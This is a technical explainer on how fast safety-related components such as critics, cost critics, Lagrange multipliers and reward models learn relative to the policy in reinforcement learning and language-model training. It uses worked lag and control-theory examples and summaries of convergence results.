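# Relative learning speeds of safety and capability components during training

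## The parts of a training run that learn, and what "faster" means

Training an AI model usually means training several parts, at once or in turn. One part learns the task, such as steering a drone, bidding in an ad auction or answering questions. Other parts are meant to keep the result within bounds, and many of these also have to learn. Most of the ones that learn estimate something about the task-learning part, such as how much harm it currently does or how good its answers are. When the task-learning part changes quickly, training relies for a while on estimates that describe an earlier version of it. How serious this problem becomes depends on how fast the two kinds of parts learn relative to each other.

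A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program runs the network on some data, computes which direction to move each parameter to improve the score (the gradient), and moves them all a little that way. The learning rate, or step size, sets how far they move. "Learning" here means repeating this process many times.

### What the parts do

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The part that acts is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every situation. A robot's actions are motor commands. For a language model, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the situation is the text so far. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over the long run.

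Long-run reward is a noisy learning signal because it arrives late and depends partly on luck. Many methods therefore train a *critic* to estimate how much reward the current policy, called the *actor* in these methods, will collect from a given situation onward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) compares the critic to a measuring instrument. A reward of 5 might be excellent on a congested network and terrible on a quiet one, and the critic supplies that context.

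A critic that lags behind the policy can misjudge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Suppose the critic values the present situation at 5.0. The policy takes an action, receives a reward of 1.2, and reaches a situation that the critic values at 4.5. That second value is multiplied by 0.99 because later reward is worth slightly less than reward now. The action therefore looks 1.2 + 0.99 × 4.5 − 5.0 = 0.655 better than expected, so training makes it more likely. Now suppose the policy has improved since the critic's estimate was last accurate, and the true value of the first situation is 6.0. The correct figure is then −0.345, and training should have made the action less likely.

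Safety enters through a second number, the *cost*, which measures unwanted behaviour such as collisions or overspending. Designers could simply subtract points from the reward instead. Bista's objection is that a penalty of 100 for a collision still leaves collisions worthwhile wherever the reward on offer is large enough. The usual alternative sets a *cost limit* and asks for the highest reward among policies that stay under it. In practice the policy trains to maximise

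R − λ(C − d),

where R is its expected total reward, C its expected total cost, d the limit, and λ the *multiplier*. The multiplier is learned too. After each measurement the training program applies

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

with α as the multiplier's step size. If the limit is 25, the measured cost 35 and α is 0.035, λ rises by 0.35. It works like a price on unsafe behaviour that goes up while the policy is over the limit and comes down when it is under. As Bista notes, a price that reacts too slowly leaves the limit broken, and one that reacts too sharply makes the policy overcautious.

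Language models need one more part, a *reward model*, because there is no ready-made reward for a helpful or harmless answer. Developers collect comparisons in which people (or other AI models) pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then fit the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a judge prefers the first answer. For scores of 3.0 and 1.2, that probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or about 86%. Training a policy to earn high scores from a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

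The reward model only approximates the judges, and it is least reliable on answers unlike the ones it was trained on. RLHF therefore usually includes a *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. The penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, which is often a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning began.

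### The stages of language-model training

Some of these parts learn at the same time. Language models are also trained in successive phases on the same parameters.

*Pretraining* comes first and is by far the largest phase. The model learns to predict text from a massive, generic corpus, and according to *Controllable AI* (2026), this is where it acquires general capabilities. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that modern runs use trillions of tokens, often hundreds or thousands per parameter, although about 20 per parameter would be the best use of the compute budget if it covered only training. Developers exceed that ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

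*Midtraining* has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data (code, mathematics, text formatted as instructions) mixed with some of the general corpus.

The rest of the training run is post-training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from a much smaller set of example inputs and good outputs. *Controllable AI* says that this brings out and formats existing capability more than it teaches new capability. *Reinforcement learning* then scores the model's own outputs with a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much of what people call safety training happens in these two phases, through demonstrations of refusing dangerous requests and comparisons that favour harmless answers.

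The sequence is less tidy in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers typically alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications.

### Four things "faster" can mean

Researchers use "faster" for at least four different properties, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

In the theory of actor-critic methods, "faster" mostly means a larger *step size*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, labels the critic's updates fast and the actor's slow, and gives the classical condition for convergence, called timescale separation: the actor's step size divided by the critic's must shrink to zero as training goes on. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) explains that the slow part is nearly constant while the fast part updates,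 and that the fast part has already settled by the time the slow part changes much.

Learning speed also depends on *update frequency*, so step sizes alone can mislead. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, compared the default settings of three widely used code libraries for training with a cost limit. The multiplier's step size was 117 times the policy's in two of them and 167 times in the third. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds because all three libraries update the multiplier once per batch of experience, while the policy takes many gradient steps on the same batch. If the policy took 100 steps per batch, a ratio of 117 would fall to little more than 1. Even that comparison assumes gradients of similar size, since the size of an update depends on both the step size and the gradient.

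Learning fast can also mean needing *few examples*. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* notes that post-training datasets are often orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining datasets. A model that starts refusing dangerous requests after a few thousand examples has learned quickly in this sense, though the change may be shallow or may not last.

Finally, "faster" can refer to *place in the order* of training. Safety training that begins after pretraining comes late even if it needs few examples, because the model already has its capabilities by then. A component can also come early and be learned slowly, as when safety data is mixed into pretraining but the model takes a long time to absorb it.

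| Component | What it has to keep up with | Which "faster" matters |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The policy's current behaviour | Step size and update frequency |
| Multiplier | The policy's current cost | Step size and update frequency |
| Reward model | The kinds of answer the policy now gives | Update frequency, which is zero if developers freeze it |
| Safety fine-tuning | Capabilities from pretraining | Examples needed, and place in the order |
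| Capability training after safety training | (It may undo the safety training) | Examples needed, and place in the order |
| Safety data in pretraining | Capabilities as they form | Place in the order |

### A simple model of lag

For parts that learn side by side, a little arithmetic captures most of the problem. Picture a follower and a target on a line. The target stands for the value that a safety part would have if it were fully up to date with the policy, and the follower for the value it actually has. At each step the follower closes a fraction r of the gap, and then the target moves on by v. So

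new gap = (1 − r) × old gap + v.

The gap stops changing when the amount the follower closes, r × gap, equals the amount the target adds, v. That happens at a gap of v/r.

With v = 0.02, the gap settles at 0.2 when r = 0.1 and at 2 when r = 0.01. The follower ends up where the target was 1/r steps ago, so it is 10 steps behind in the first case and 100 in the second. The slow follower's larger gap takes time to appear, so a short test run could easily miss it. If both followers start level with the target, the gaps after 10 steps are only 0.13 and 0.19. The quick follower gets within 1% of its final gap after about 44 steps, while the slow one needs about 460.

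The final gap depends only on the ratio of v to r. If r stays at 0.1 but the policy moves ten times faster, with v = 0.2, the gap again settles at 2, just as it would if the safety part were ten times slower. (It settles sooner than in that case, because r sets the pace of settling.) An engineer who raises only the policy's step size therefore slows the safety parts relative to the policy. Update frequency also affects relative speed. A follower with r = 0.01 that updates ten times between moves of the target closes 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of the gap each time, nearly as much as a follower with r = 0.1 closes in one update.

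The formula also gives an upper bound on the typical gap in any number of dimensions. In *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities*, Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024) prove that if a method multiplies its distance to a fixed solution by at most a constant C < 1 at each step, the sum of squared gaps is at most 1/(1 − C)² times the sum of the target's squared movements, plus a term for the starting gap. With C = 1 − r and a steady movement v, the typical gap over a long run is therefore at most v/r. The ratio also appears for real critics in *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020), where the bound on the critic's average squared error includes a term for the actor's drift that scales as the square of the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's.

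### Where the model stops applying

A frozen part has r = 0, so the gap has no steady value v/r. It grows by v at every step for as long as the policy keeps moving in the same direction, reaching 2 after 100 steps and 20 after 1,000. A reward model that developers fit once and never retrain is frozen in this way. A KL penalty helps by discouraging the policy from moving far from its reference, but it doesn't make the follower move.

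The arithmetic also seems to recommend making r as large as possible, and that is wrong once measurements are noisy. A critic learns from a limited sample of experience, and a multiplier from a cost averaged over a handful of attempts. A part that closes most of the gap at each step closes most of the gap to the noise too. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, make the trade-off exact for a standard class of well-behaved problems. Once the starting error has faded, the expected squared gap is at most, up to a constant factor,

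ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))².

Here η is the step size, σ² bounds the variance of the noise, Δ bounds the target's typical movement per step, and μ describes how steeply the error rises away from the target. The product μη corresponds to r in the lag model and Δ corresponds to v, so the second term is the square of that model's gap. The first term comes from noise and grows with the step size.

When μ = 1, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.02, a step size of 0.01 gives a noise term of 0.01 and a drift term of 4. A step size of 0.5 gives a noise term of 0.5 and a drift term near zero. A step size of 0.1, close to the best value of about 0.093, gives 0.1 and 0.04. The best step size grows only as the two-thirds power of the target's speed, so if the policy moves eight times faster, the safety part needs a step size about four times larger, unless that exceeds the largest stable step.

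Too large a step can cause problems even without noise. In the lag model, the follower overshoots when r is above 1, and when r is above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. Hadiji and colleagues studied plain gradient descent with a constant step on problems that vary periodically, and found that it could converge, cycle, behave chaotically or diverge, depending on the step size.

Another simplification in the model is that the target moves at its own pace whatever the follower does, which matters a good deal for safety. In a real run, the policy responds to the critic and the multiplier, so the follower affects its own target. The policy and the multiplier can then oscillate around the cost limit instead of one trailing the other at a steady distance.

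v/r is much less useful for the stages of language-model training, because safety fine-tuning and a later round of capability training do not run at the same time. While the safety data is in use, no separate capability target is moving. Once that data is gone, nothing renews the safety behaviour, so the safety side has r = 0 from then on. Whether a gap then opens depends on whether the new training disturbs the parameters that the safety behaviour relies on, and only experiments can determine that.

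## Critics that learn slower or faster than the policy

Researchers have studied the critic longer than any other component that must track a changing policy, and its errors directly affect the next policy update.

### One update, step by step

In the simplest actor-critic method, the training program repeats the comparison from the previous section after every action (here without the discount on later reward):

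δ = reward + value of next state − value of current state.

The program adds this δ times the critic's step size to the critic's value for the current state. It also makes the chosen action more likely, or less likely if δ is negative, by an amount proportional to δ times the actor's step size.

Suppose a state offers two actions, left and right, and the policy picks each half the time. Neither brings an immediate reward. Under the current policy, left leads to a state worth 6 and right to a state worth 4, so the starting state is worth 5. The correct δ is +1 for left and −1 for right, and training shifts the policy towards left. Now suppose the critic still reflects an earlier policy that earned only 2 from the left-hand state. Its estimates are then 2 for that state and 3 for the starting state, so δ is −1 for left and +1 for right. Training shifts the policy towards right by as much as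 it should have shifted it towards left.

Some errors are much less harmful. If the critic were out of date only about the starting state, δ would be +3 for left and +1 for right. Both actions would look good, but left would still look better by the same margin, and over many samples the policy would shift towards left at the correct rate. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* gives the general rule that subtracting any number that depends only on the state leaves the expected policy update unchanged. This rule covers the earlier example, in which the critic valued a state at 5.0 instead of 6.0. Such an error can misdirect a single update and makes training noisier, but it averages out, unlike errors about where different actions lead.

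Staleness can also come from asynchronous training, which is common for large language models. Some machines generate answers while others update the parameters, so the answers come from a policy several versions old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a critic fitted to such answers in the ordinary way converges to the value of the old policy. The resulting error is largest near the start of an answer, where most of the text is still to come.

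In practice, that error probably doesn't average out like the one above, although in theory it should because it depends only on the text so far. The likely reason is that the usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), ignores parts of an update that would move the policy too far, and the sign of the estimated advantage affects which parts it ignores. BRACE corrects the critic's training targets towards the current policy over a short stretch of tokens and uses the actual final reward beyond that. Across four tasks, it beat methods that correct only the policy's side on 13 of 16 metrics, and training stayed stable with a gap of 50 versions.

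*Le Critique* (2026) describes a training system that reuses old answers for several critic updates, on the grounds that value training generally tolerates staler data than policy updates do. The paper reports no experiment to support this design rationale, and the system still limits the age of the data.

### Why the proofs want a faster critic

One way to rule out these errors is to make the critic learn so fast that it has always caught up with the policy. Borkar published the general theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation in 1997, and Konda and Tsitsiklis applied it to actor-critic methods in 2000. Stochastic approximation means solving a problem from noisy measurements by taking smaller and smaller steps. The step sizes must add up to infinity so that training can reach a distant solution, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the effect of the noise fades. With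 two learners, the theory also requires timescale separation, the shrinking ratio of step sizes described earlier.

That separation lets the proof split one hard problem into two easier ones. When the policy is nearly fixed and the critic's estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, finding the right weights is a linear problem with a single solution under standard conditions. Once the critic has reached that solution, the policy follows the correct gradient, except for errors caused by what the features cannot represent. Together, the two parts approximate *policy iteration*, a textbook method that evaluates a policy fully, improves it, and repeats.

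The classical argument covers only the limit of endless training. In *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods*, Wu, Zhang, Xu and Gu work out what happens after a finite number of steps t. The actor's step size shrinks as t^−σ and the critic's as t^−ν, with ν below σ so that the critic's steps stay larger. Up to constants, the critic's average squared error is at most

t^−(1−ν) + (log t) × t^−ν + t^−2(σ−ν).

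The first term is left over from the critic's starting error, the second comes from noise, and the third comes from the policy's drift.

With ν = 0.4, the drift term is t^−0.4 when σ = 0.6 and t^−0.2 when σ = 0.5. After a million steps, these are about 0.004 and 0.063, ignoring constants. The difference grows with the accuracy required. Cutting the drift term to a tenth of its size takes about 316 times as many steps when σ = 0.6 and 100,000 times as many when σ = 0.5.

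Slowing the actor further would shrink the drift, but then the actor would hardly learn. The bound on its progress includes a term t^−(1−σ). At σ = 0.9 and ν = 0.4, the critic's drift term shrinks as t^−1, but the actor's term shrinks as t^−0.1 and is still 0.25 after a million steps. The best compromise is σ = 0.6 and ν = 0.4, which makes 1 − σ, ν and 2(σ − ν) equal. The number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient down to a small value ε (beyond the part due to the critic's features) then grows as ε^−2.5. With σ = 0.5 and ν = 0.4, the same bound gives ε^−5.

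Pausing the policy until the critic converges is no better. Earlier analyses restarted the critic and let it converge before every policy update, which took on the order of ε^−4 samples. Wu and colleagues attribute this sample count to the restarts, which discard everything the critic learned about a policy that may have changed only slightly.

### Proofs that do without a faster critic

Fu, Yang and Wang (2020) observe in *Single-Timescale Actor-Critic Provably Finds Globally Optimal Policy* that most practical implementations update the actor and critic together, with step sizes that never separate as the two-timescale rule requires. The critic then never catches up with the policy, so the policy's update direction is always somewhat wrong.

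They still prove convergence, using an argument that depends on discounting. If reward one step later counts for 0.99 as much, a full critic update multiplies the worst-case error by at most 0.99. The next policy update adds some new error, but the old errors keep shrinking, so the total stays bounded. After K rounds, the gap between the policy and the best possible one is at most of order K^−1/2, so reducing this bound tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

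According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026), Castro and Meir first proved eventual convergence for a single timescale in 2009. Later proofs rely on much weaker assumptions. *Achieving ε^−2 Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) assumes only that, under at least one policy, every state can eventually be reached from every other.

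*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) swaps the two speeds, so that the critic learns more slowly than the actor, and proves that the method still converges. The fast actor settles on whichever action looks best under the critic's current values. The slow critic then moves each value a little towards what that action would bring. This imitates the textbook method of *value iteration*. The critic's values approach those of the best possible policy, and because that target doesn't change as the actor learns, the critic can learn slowly.

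Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two orderings on grid worlds of 400 to 10,000 states, for 100 million steps each. Average rewards were almost identical (91.6 for the usual ordering and 92.2 for the reversed one in the first setting). Five of the settings stored a separate value for each state. In three of these, the reversed version's value estimates were far more accurate, with an error of 17.6 against 79.3 in one. In the other two, the estimates were about equally accurate.

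That proof covers only the stored-table case. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends it to critics built from features and gives the first finite-time bound. The number of samples required grows as ε^−(2+δ), where δ is now a positive constant that shrinks as the two speeds approach each other. With exponents of 0.5 for the actor and 0.51 for the critic, the growth rate is ε^−2.08.

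Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, reduced the sample complexity to ε^−2 by making the actor faster than the critic by a factor of only √(log t). This factor grows without limit, as the two-timescale argument requires, but it is about 3.7 after a million steps, so in practice the two step sizes hardly amount to separate timescales.

The 2025 result has two weaknesses. First, its best rate requires both step sizes to shrink roughly as t^−0.5. The squares of such steps have an infinite sum, so the classical guarantee of eventual convergence holds only if the steps shrink slightly faster, which makes the rate slightly worse. Second, one of its assumptions cannot hold as written for a policy with more than one parameter, because it requires the gradient from a single action to have a component in every direction at once. The theorem needs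 a corrected assumption, though the rate may well still hold under it.

| Work | Faster part | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Critic | ε^−2.5 samples | Critic built from fixed features; the environment quickly forgets its starting state under every policy |
| Fu and colleagues | Neither | Shortfall of order K^−1/2 | Discounted reward; policy updates with a KL penalty; linear models or suitably designed deep networks |
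| *Achieving ε^−2 Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* | Neither | ε^−2 samples | Some policy connects all states |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Actor | Eventual convergence | A stored value for every state; every state and action keeps receiving updates |
| Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024 | Actor | ε^−(2+δ) samples | As for Wu and colleagues, plus a smoothness condition that standard softmax policies violate |
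| Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025 | Actor, barely | ε^−2 samples | A weaker smoothness condition, plus the one that needs repair |

The exponents do not rank the methods. For Wu and colleagues ε limits the squared gradient of the policy's performance, and for Panda and Bhatnagar it limits the critic's squared error. Still, the table shows that a faster critic is sufficient for convergence and not necessary. (The 2025 paper also adds a cost limit, with a multiplier that learns more slowly than either the actor or the critic.)

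These convergence guarantees offer little assurance of safety, because none of them limits how badly the policy behaves during training. In the reversed scheme, the critic's values are also a poor guide to the policy's current behavior, because they are converging toward the value of a different policy.

### Warming up the critic in language-model training

Engineers mostly use cruder methods than carefully shrinking step sizes. TD3, an algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2018 for tasks such as controlling simulated robots, updates the policy once for every two critic updates. This gives the critic time to reduce its errors before they affect the policy.

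In language models, the critic's starting point has turned out to matter at least as much as its learning speed. Developers commonly start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both score text. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that this makes training fail on problems that need long written reasoning. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, so when it is used as a critic, its values rise as the answer nears completion. Each step then looks better than expected, and these errors add up most for early tokens. As a result, training favours the early tokens, answers get shorter, and the model loses the long reasoning that these problems need.

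The critic's step size in these experiments was twice the policy's (2 × 10^−6 against 10^−6), but this was not enough to make up for the critic's inaccurate initial value estimates. The solution was to freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the rewards those answers received until its predictions became accurate. The policy started learning only after that.

Yuan and colleagues also fixed a problem with how the reward reaches early tokens. PPO typically multiplies the influence of later events by 0.95 for every token in between. A reward 100 tokens away therefore counts for 0.95^100, or about 0.006, of its full size, so the critic learns mostly from its own estimates. They removed this decay for the critic but kept it for the policy, where it reduces noise.

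The tests of both changes used a model with 32 billion parameters and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Ordinary PPO scored 5.6%. Pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4%, and also removing the decay raised it to 41.9%. In a longer-answer setting, the full method scored 48.8%, against 38.9% for GRPO, a method with no critic. On GPQA, a set of science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead (49.4% against 48.8%). Most of the training problems were mathematical.

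The best length for the warm-up is less clear. After 100 steps of policy training, models scored 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest warm-up overfitted the critic. But when each model had 32 attempts at every problem, the 100-step and 150-step models scored about the same (63.3% and 63.6%), so the evidence against a longer warm-up is weak.

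GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the critic, which avoids the problem of keeping it in step with the policy. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, every token in a correct answer gets a score of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. When the samples are fresh, the average reflects the current policy's performance on that prompt.

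The drawback is that wasted steps in a correct answer get the same credit as the decisive one. Staleness can also return in asynchronous training. As Zhao and colleagues note, the program cannot compute the average until the slowest answer in the group is finished, and the policy may have been updated by then.

The best results have alternated between systems with and without a critic. *DAPO* (2025), which has no critic, scored 50 on the 2024 AIME. *VAPO* (2025), which keeps a critic and pretrains it, reached 60.4 from the same base model, with no crashes across several runs. This shows that a well-prepared critic doesn't have to hold training back. The ten-point lead doesn't measure the value of the critic alone, because VAPO also adjusts the decay to the length of the answer and borrows several techniques from critic-free methods, including group sampling.

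Some recent pretraining is meant to prepare the critic for policies that do not exist yet. *S3AC* (2026) compared a critic pretrained on answers from policies of different strengths with one pretrained only on the initial policy's answers. The critic trained on varied policies predicted rewards more accurately early in training and led to a better final policy for the same number of policy updates. The other critic narrowed the accuracy gap as it adapted, but by then the policy had already been learning from its less accurate estimates.

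*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses a critic that writes out reasoning before it predicts a value. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the policy so that the critic can keep up with the policy. Each iteration takes about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO.

### Critics that predict cost

Systems that train under a cost limit usually have two critics. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one predicts future reward and the other predicts future cost, and training favours actions with a lower cost than the cost critic's estimate for the state.

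The reward critic and the cost critic need different kinds of accuracy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as it still ranks the actions correctly. A cost critic's estimates must also be correct in absolute terms when training compares them with a fixed limit. Suppose two actions have true costs of 30 and 35 and the limit is 25. A critic that underestimates both by 10 ranks them correctly, but its estimates of 20 and 25 wrongly place both actions within the limit.

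For a cost critic, it also matters whether the lag makes the estimate too low or too high. Suppose that training for reward makes a policy take more risks, so its true cost rises by 1 at every update, while the critic closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the true cost each time. Under the lag model from the previous section, the estimate ends up 10 too low, for example 24 when the true cost is 34. If the policy were becoming more careful, the same lag would make the estimate too high, which would sacrifice some reward but not allow dangerous actions.

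Underestimates of cost are worst early in training. A new neural network often starts with outputs near zero, so a new cost critic often predicts that every action is safe. It has to learn about failures from examples, and if those come only from the policy's own experience, the policy must fail first. If the policy learns about cost only through the critic, raising the multiplier helps little at this stage, because weighting a cost estimate more heavily doesn't favor safe actions when the estimate is the same for every action.

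A cost critic can also underestimate costs without lagging behind the policy. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this to policy training, which favours actions with a low estimated cost whenever the multiplier is above zero, including actions whose estimates are low only by chance.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four, so the chosen action's estimated cost averages 9. The critic then uses that figure as a training target for earlier states, which spreads the error to their estimates. In the paper's tests, a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with a multiplier added, severely underestimated costs and complied poorly with the limit.

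*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost as the main reason methods with and without a multiplier often exceed their cost limits during training. It also observes that changing the policy slowly does not fully remove this kind of selection error. Its remedy stores high-cost regions in memory and adds an artificial cost that steers the policy away from them.

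Pretraining the cost critic on recorded data would deal with the problem of starting untrained, much as it did for Yuan and colleagues' reward critic, if the data contain enough failures. It would not correct the selection error. *Don't Trade Off Safety* warns that training on data collected by other policies can itself produce underestimates.

The more common answer is to deliberately estimate cost pessimistically. Both *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Don't Trade Off Safety* replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, which the true cost is unlikely to exceed. In the second paper, this bound is the average estimate of several trained cost critics plus k times the standard deviation of their estimates.

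*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a pessimistic critic, which overestimates the probability of failure, and proves that the actual probability stays bounded throughout training. Pessimism reduces the danger early in training, but some failures still occurred in the experiments even with the permitted threshold set to zero. The paper attributes these failures mainly to the critic's early inaccuracy, which the proof could not fully account for.

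Pessimism also shrinks the set of policies that training will accept. Suppose several critics estimate the cost of a familiar route at 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With k = 2, the cautious estimate is 22, below the limit of 25. An unfamiliar route has the same average estimate but a standard deviation of 4, so its cautious estimate is 28. The policy learns to avoid it, even if its true cost is 20. If the policy then avoids the route entirely, it collects no new data there, and the critics' estimates remain spread out. A smaller k would let the policy try the route, but risks real failures if the average estimate is too low.

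## Penalty multipliers that lag behind the policy

Even a perfect cost critic does not restrain a policy by itself. The restraint comes from the penalty on the cost, and the strength of that penalty has to keep up with the policy too. As in the first section, the policy trains to maximise R − λ(C − d), and the multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d)).

K is the step size, written as α in the first section. For a typical task, there is some value λ* at which the best policy exactly meets the limit. Nobody knows λ* in advance, so training usually starts with λ at or near zero and lets it rise. The penalty is too weak until λ reaches λ*.

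### Why cost and multiplier swing out of step

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The cost corresponds to the temperature, the limit to the thermostat setting, and λ to the cooling power. A controller can respond to the current error (proportional control), the running total of past errors (integral control), or how fast the error is changing (derivative control). The standard multiplier update is pure integral control because it adds K times the latest excess to a running total.

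An integral controller keeps raising the penalty multiplier λ for as long as the cost exceeds its limit, so it eventually removes a steady violation, but it tends to overshoot. λ peaks when the cost comes back down to the limit. The penalty is then stronger than it needs to be, so the cost drops below the limit. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to the limit, and by then the penalty is too weak to keep the cost from exceeding it. The peaks in λ therefore come a quarter of a cycle after the peaks in cost. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot that had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. With a cost limit of 200 per episode, the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training.

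### How much violation it takes to raise the multiplier

Suppose λ starts at 0 and stays positive after that. After n updates it equals K times the sum of all the excesses so far, so

(C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + … + (Cₙ − d) = λₙ/K.

The left side is the net accumulated violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes λ as the same running sum to show that the standard update is an integral controller. Because the identity follows from the update rule alone, it holds for any environment and any way of training the policy. If a task needs λ* = 2 and K is 0.01, the policy has to exceed the limit by a net total of 200 before the penalty is strong enough, compared with 20 if K is 0.1.

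Starting from a positive λ₀ reduces the total to (λₙ − λ₀)/K. This total is the *net* violation, so periods under the limit offset periods over it, and the violations alone can add up to more. Because the update uses max(0, ·), staying under the limit once λ is zero does not offset later violations. The policy has exceeded the limit by a net λ/K since λ was last zero, regardless of what happened earlier in the run.

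### A worked example

Consider a policy with one adjustable number x, such as a robot's speed. The reward is 4x − x²/2, the cost is x, and the limit is 1. Without the limit the best choice would be x = 4. Let the policy follow the slope of its objective at rate 1, and let both quantities change continuously:

dx/dt = 4 − x − λ
dλ/dt = K(x − 1)

x and λ both stop changing only when x = 1 and λ = 3. Training starts at x = 1 and λ = 0, so the policy is exactly on the limit but there is no penalty to keep it there.

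| K | Highest x | Net violation | How x approaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 300 | Very slowly: x is still above 2 after 100 units of time |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 12 | As fast as it can without oscillating |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | It oscillates, first dipping to about 0.7 |

With K = 0.01, the policy gets almost as far as it would with no limit. With K = 1, the violation is much smaller, but λ overshoots to about 3.5 and the policy is overcautious for a while. Counting only the time above the limit, the total violation is about 3.6 instead of 3.

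Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + dx/dt + K(x − 1) = 0.

This is the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. K is the stiffness of the spring, and the middle term is the friction. If K is above 0.25, the weight swings past its resting point. Otherwise, it returns slowly without crossing that point.

Platt and Barr derived the general form in 1988. As Stooke and colleagues present it, with x now standing for all the policy's parameters,

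ẍ + Aẋ + K g(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

Each dot marks a rate of change over time, f is the loss (here, minus the reward), g is C − d, ∇g is the gradient of g, and ∇² measures curvature. Platt and Barr proved that training converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint if A is positive definite, meaning that the combined surface curves upward in every direction.

All the friction in this equation comes from curvature. If the reward in the example were 4x − 0.1x², its curvature would be 0.2 instead of 1, and oscillation would begin at K = 0.01. With a linear reward of 4x, there would be no friction and the oscillation would never die out. In neural networks, A is not guaranteed to be positive definite.

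Whether this system oscillates depends on the curvature and on the ratio of the policy's speed to the multiplier's. If x moved at rate η instead of 1, oscillation would begin at K = η/4, so a policy that learns ten times faster allows the multiplier to learn ten times faster before the system oscillates.

### Why the convergence proof needs a slow multiplier

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and train an actor and a critic on the result. They prove that training converges to a policy within the cost limit if the critic learns faster than the policy, as in the two-timescale argument for critics, and the multiplier λ learns more slowly than both. By the time λ changes, the policy has fully adapted to the current penalty, so a cost above the limit means the penalty is too small.

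The proof requires the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's to shrink to zero. It also assumes that a policy which keeps reducing its cost can never get stuck above the limit. A robot with a limit on average torque (the turning force of its motors) is a favourable case, because it can always apply no torque. Where the assumption fails, training may settle on a policy that still breaks the limit.

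Stooke and colleagues point out that if the multiplier is slower than the policy, training may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. In the example above, K = 0.01 fits this ordering and avoids oscillation, but it produces 100 times the net violation of K = 1. Like the proofs for critics, the theorem covers only the end point of training. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot can damage itself or its surroundings.

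Actual step sizes often depart from the theory. In Tessler and colleagues' robot experiments, the policy's step size was 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the critic's was half that, although the theory requires the critic's to be larger. The multiplier's was 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 600 times smaller than the policy's. At that rate, λ can rise from 0 to 0.1 only after an accumulated excess cost of 200,000, in the program's units. By contrast, the libraries that Baelde surveyed nominally use a far larger step size for the multiplier than for the policy.

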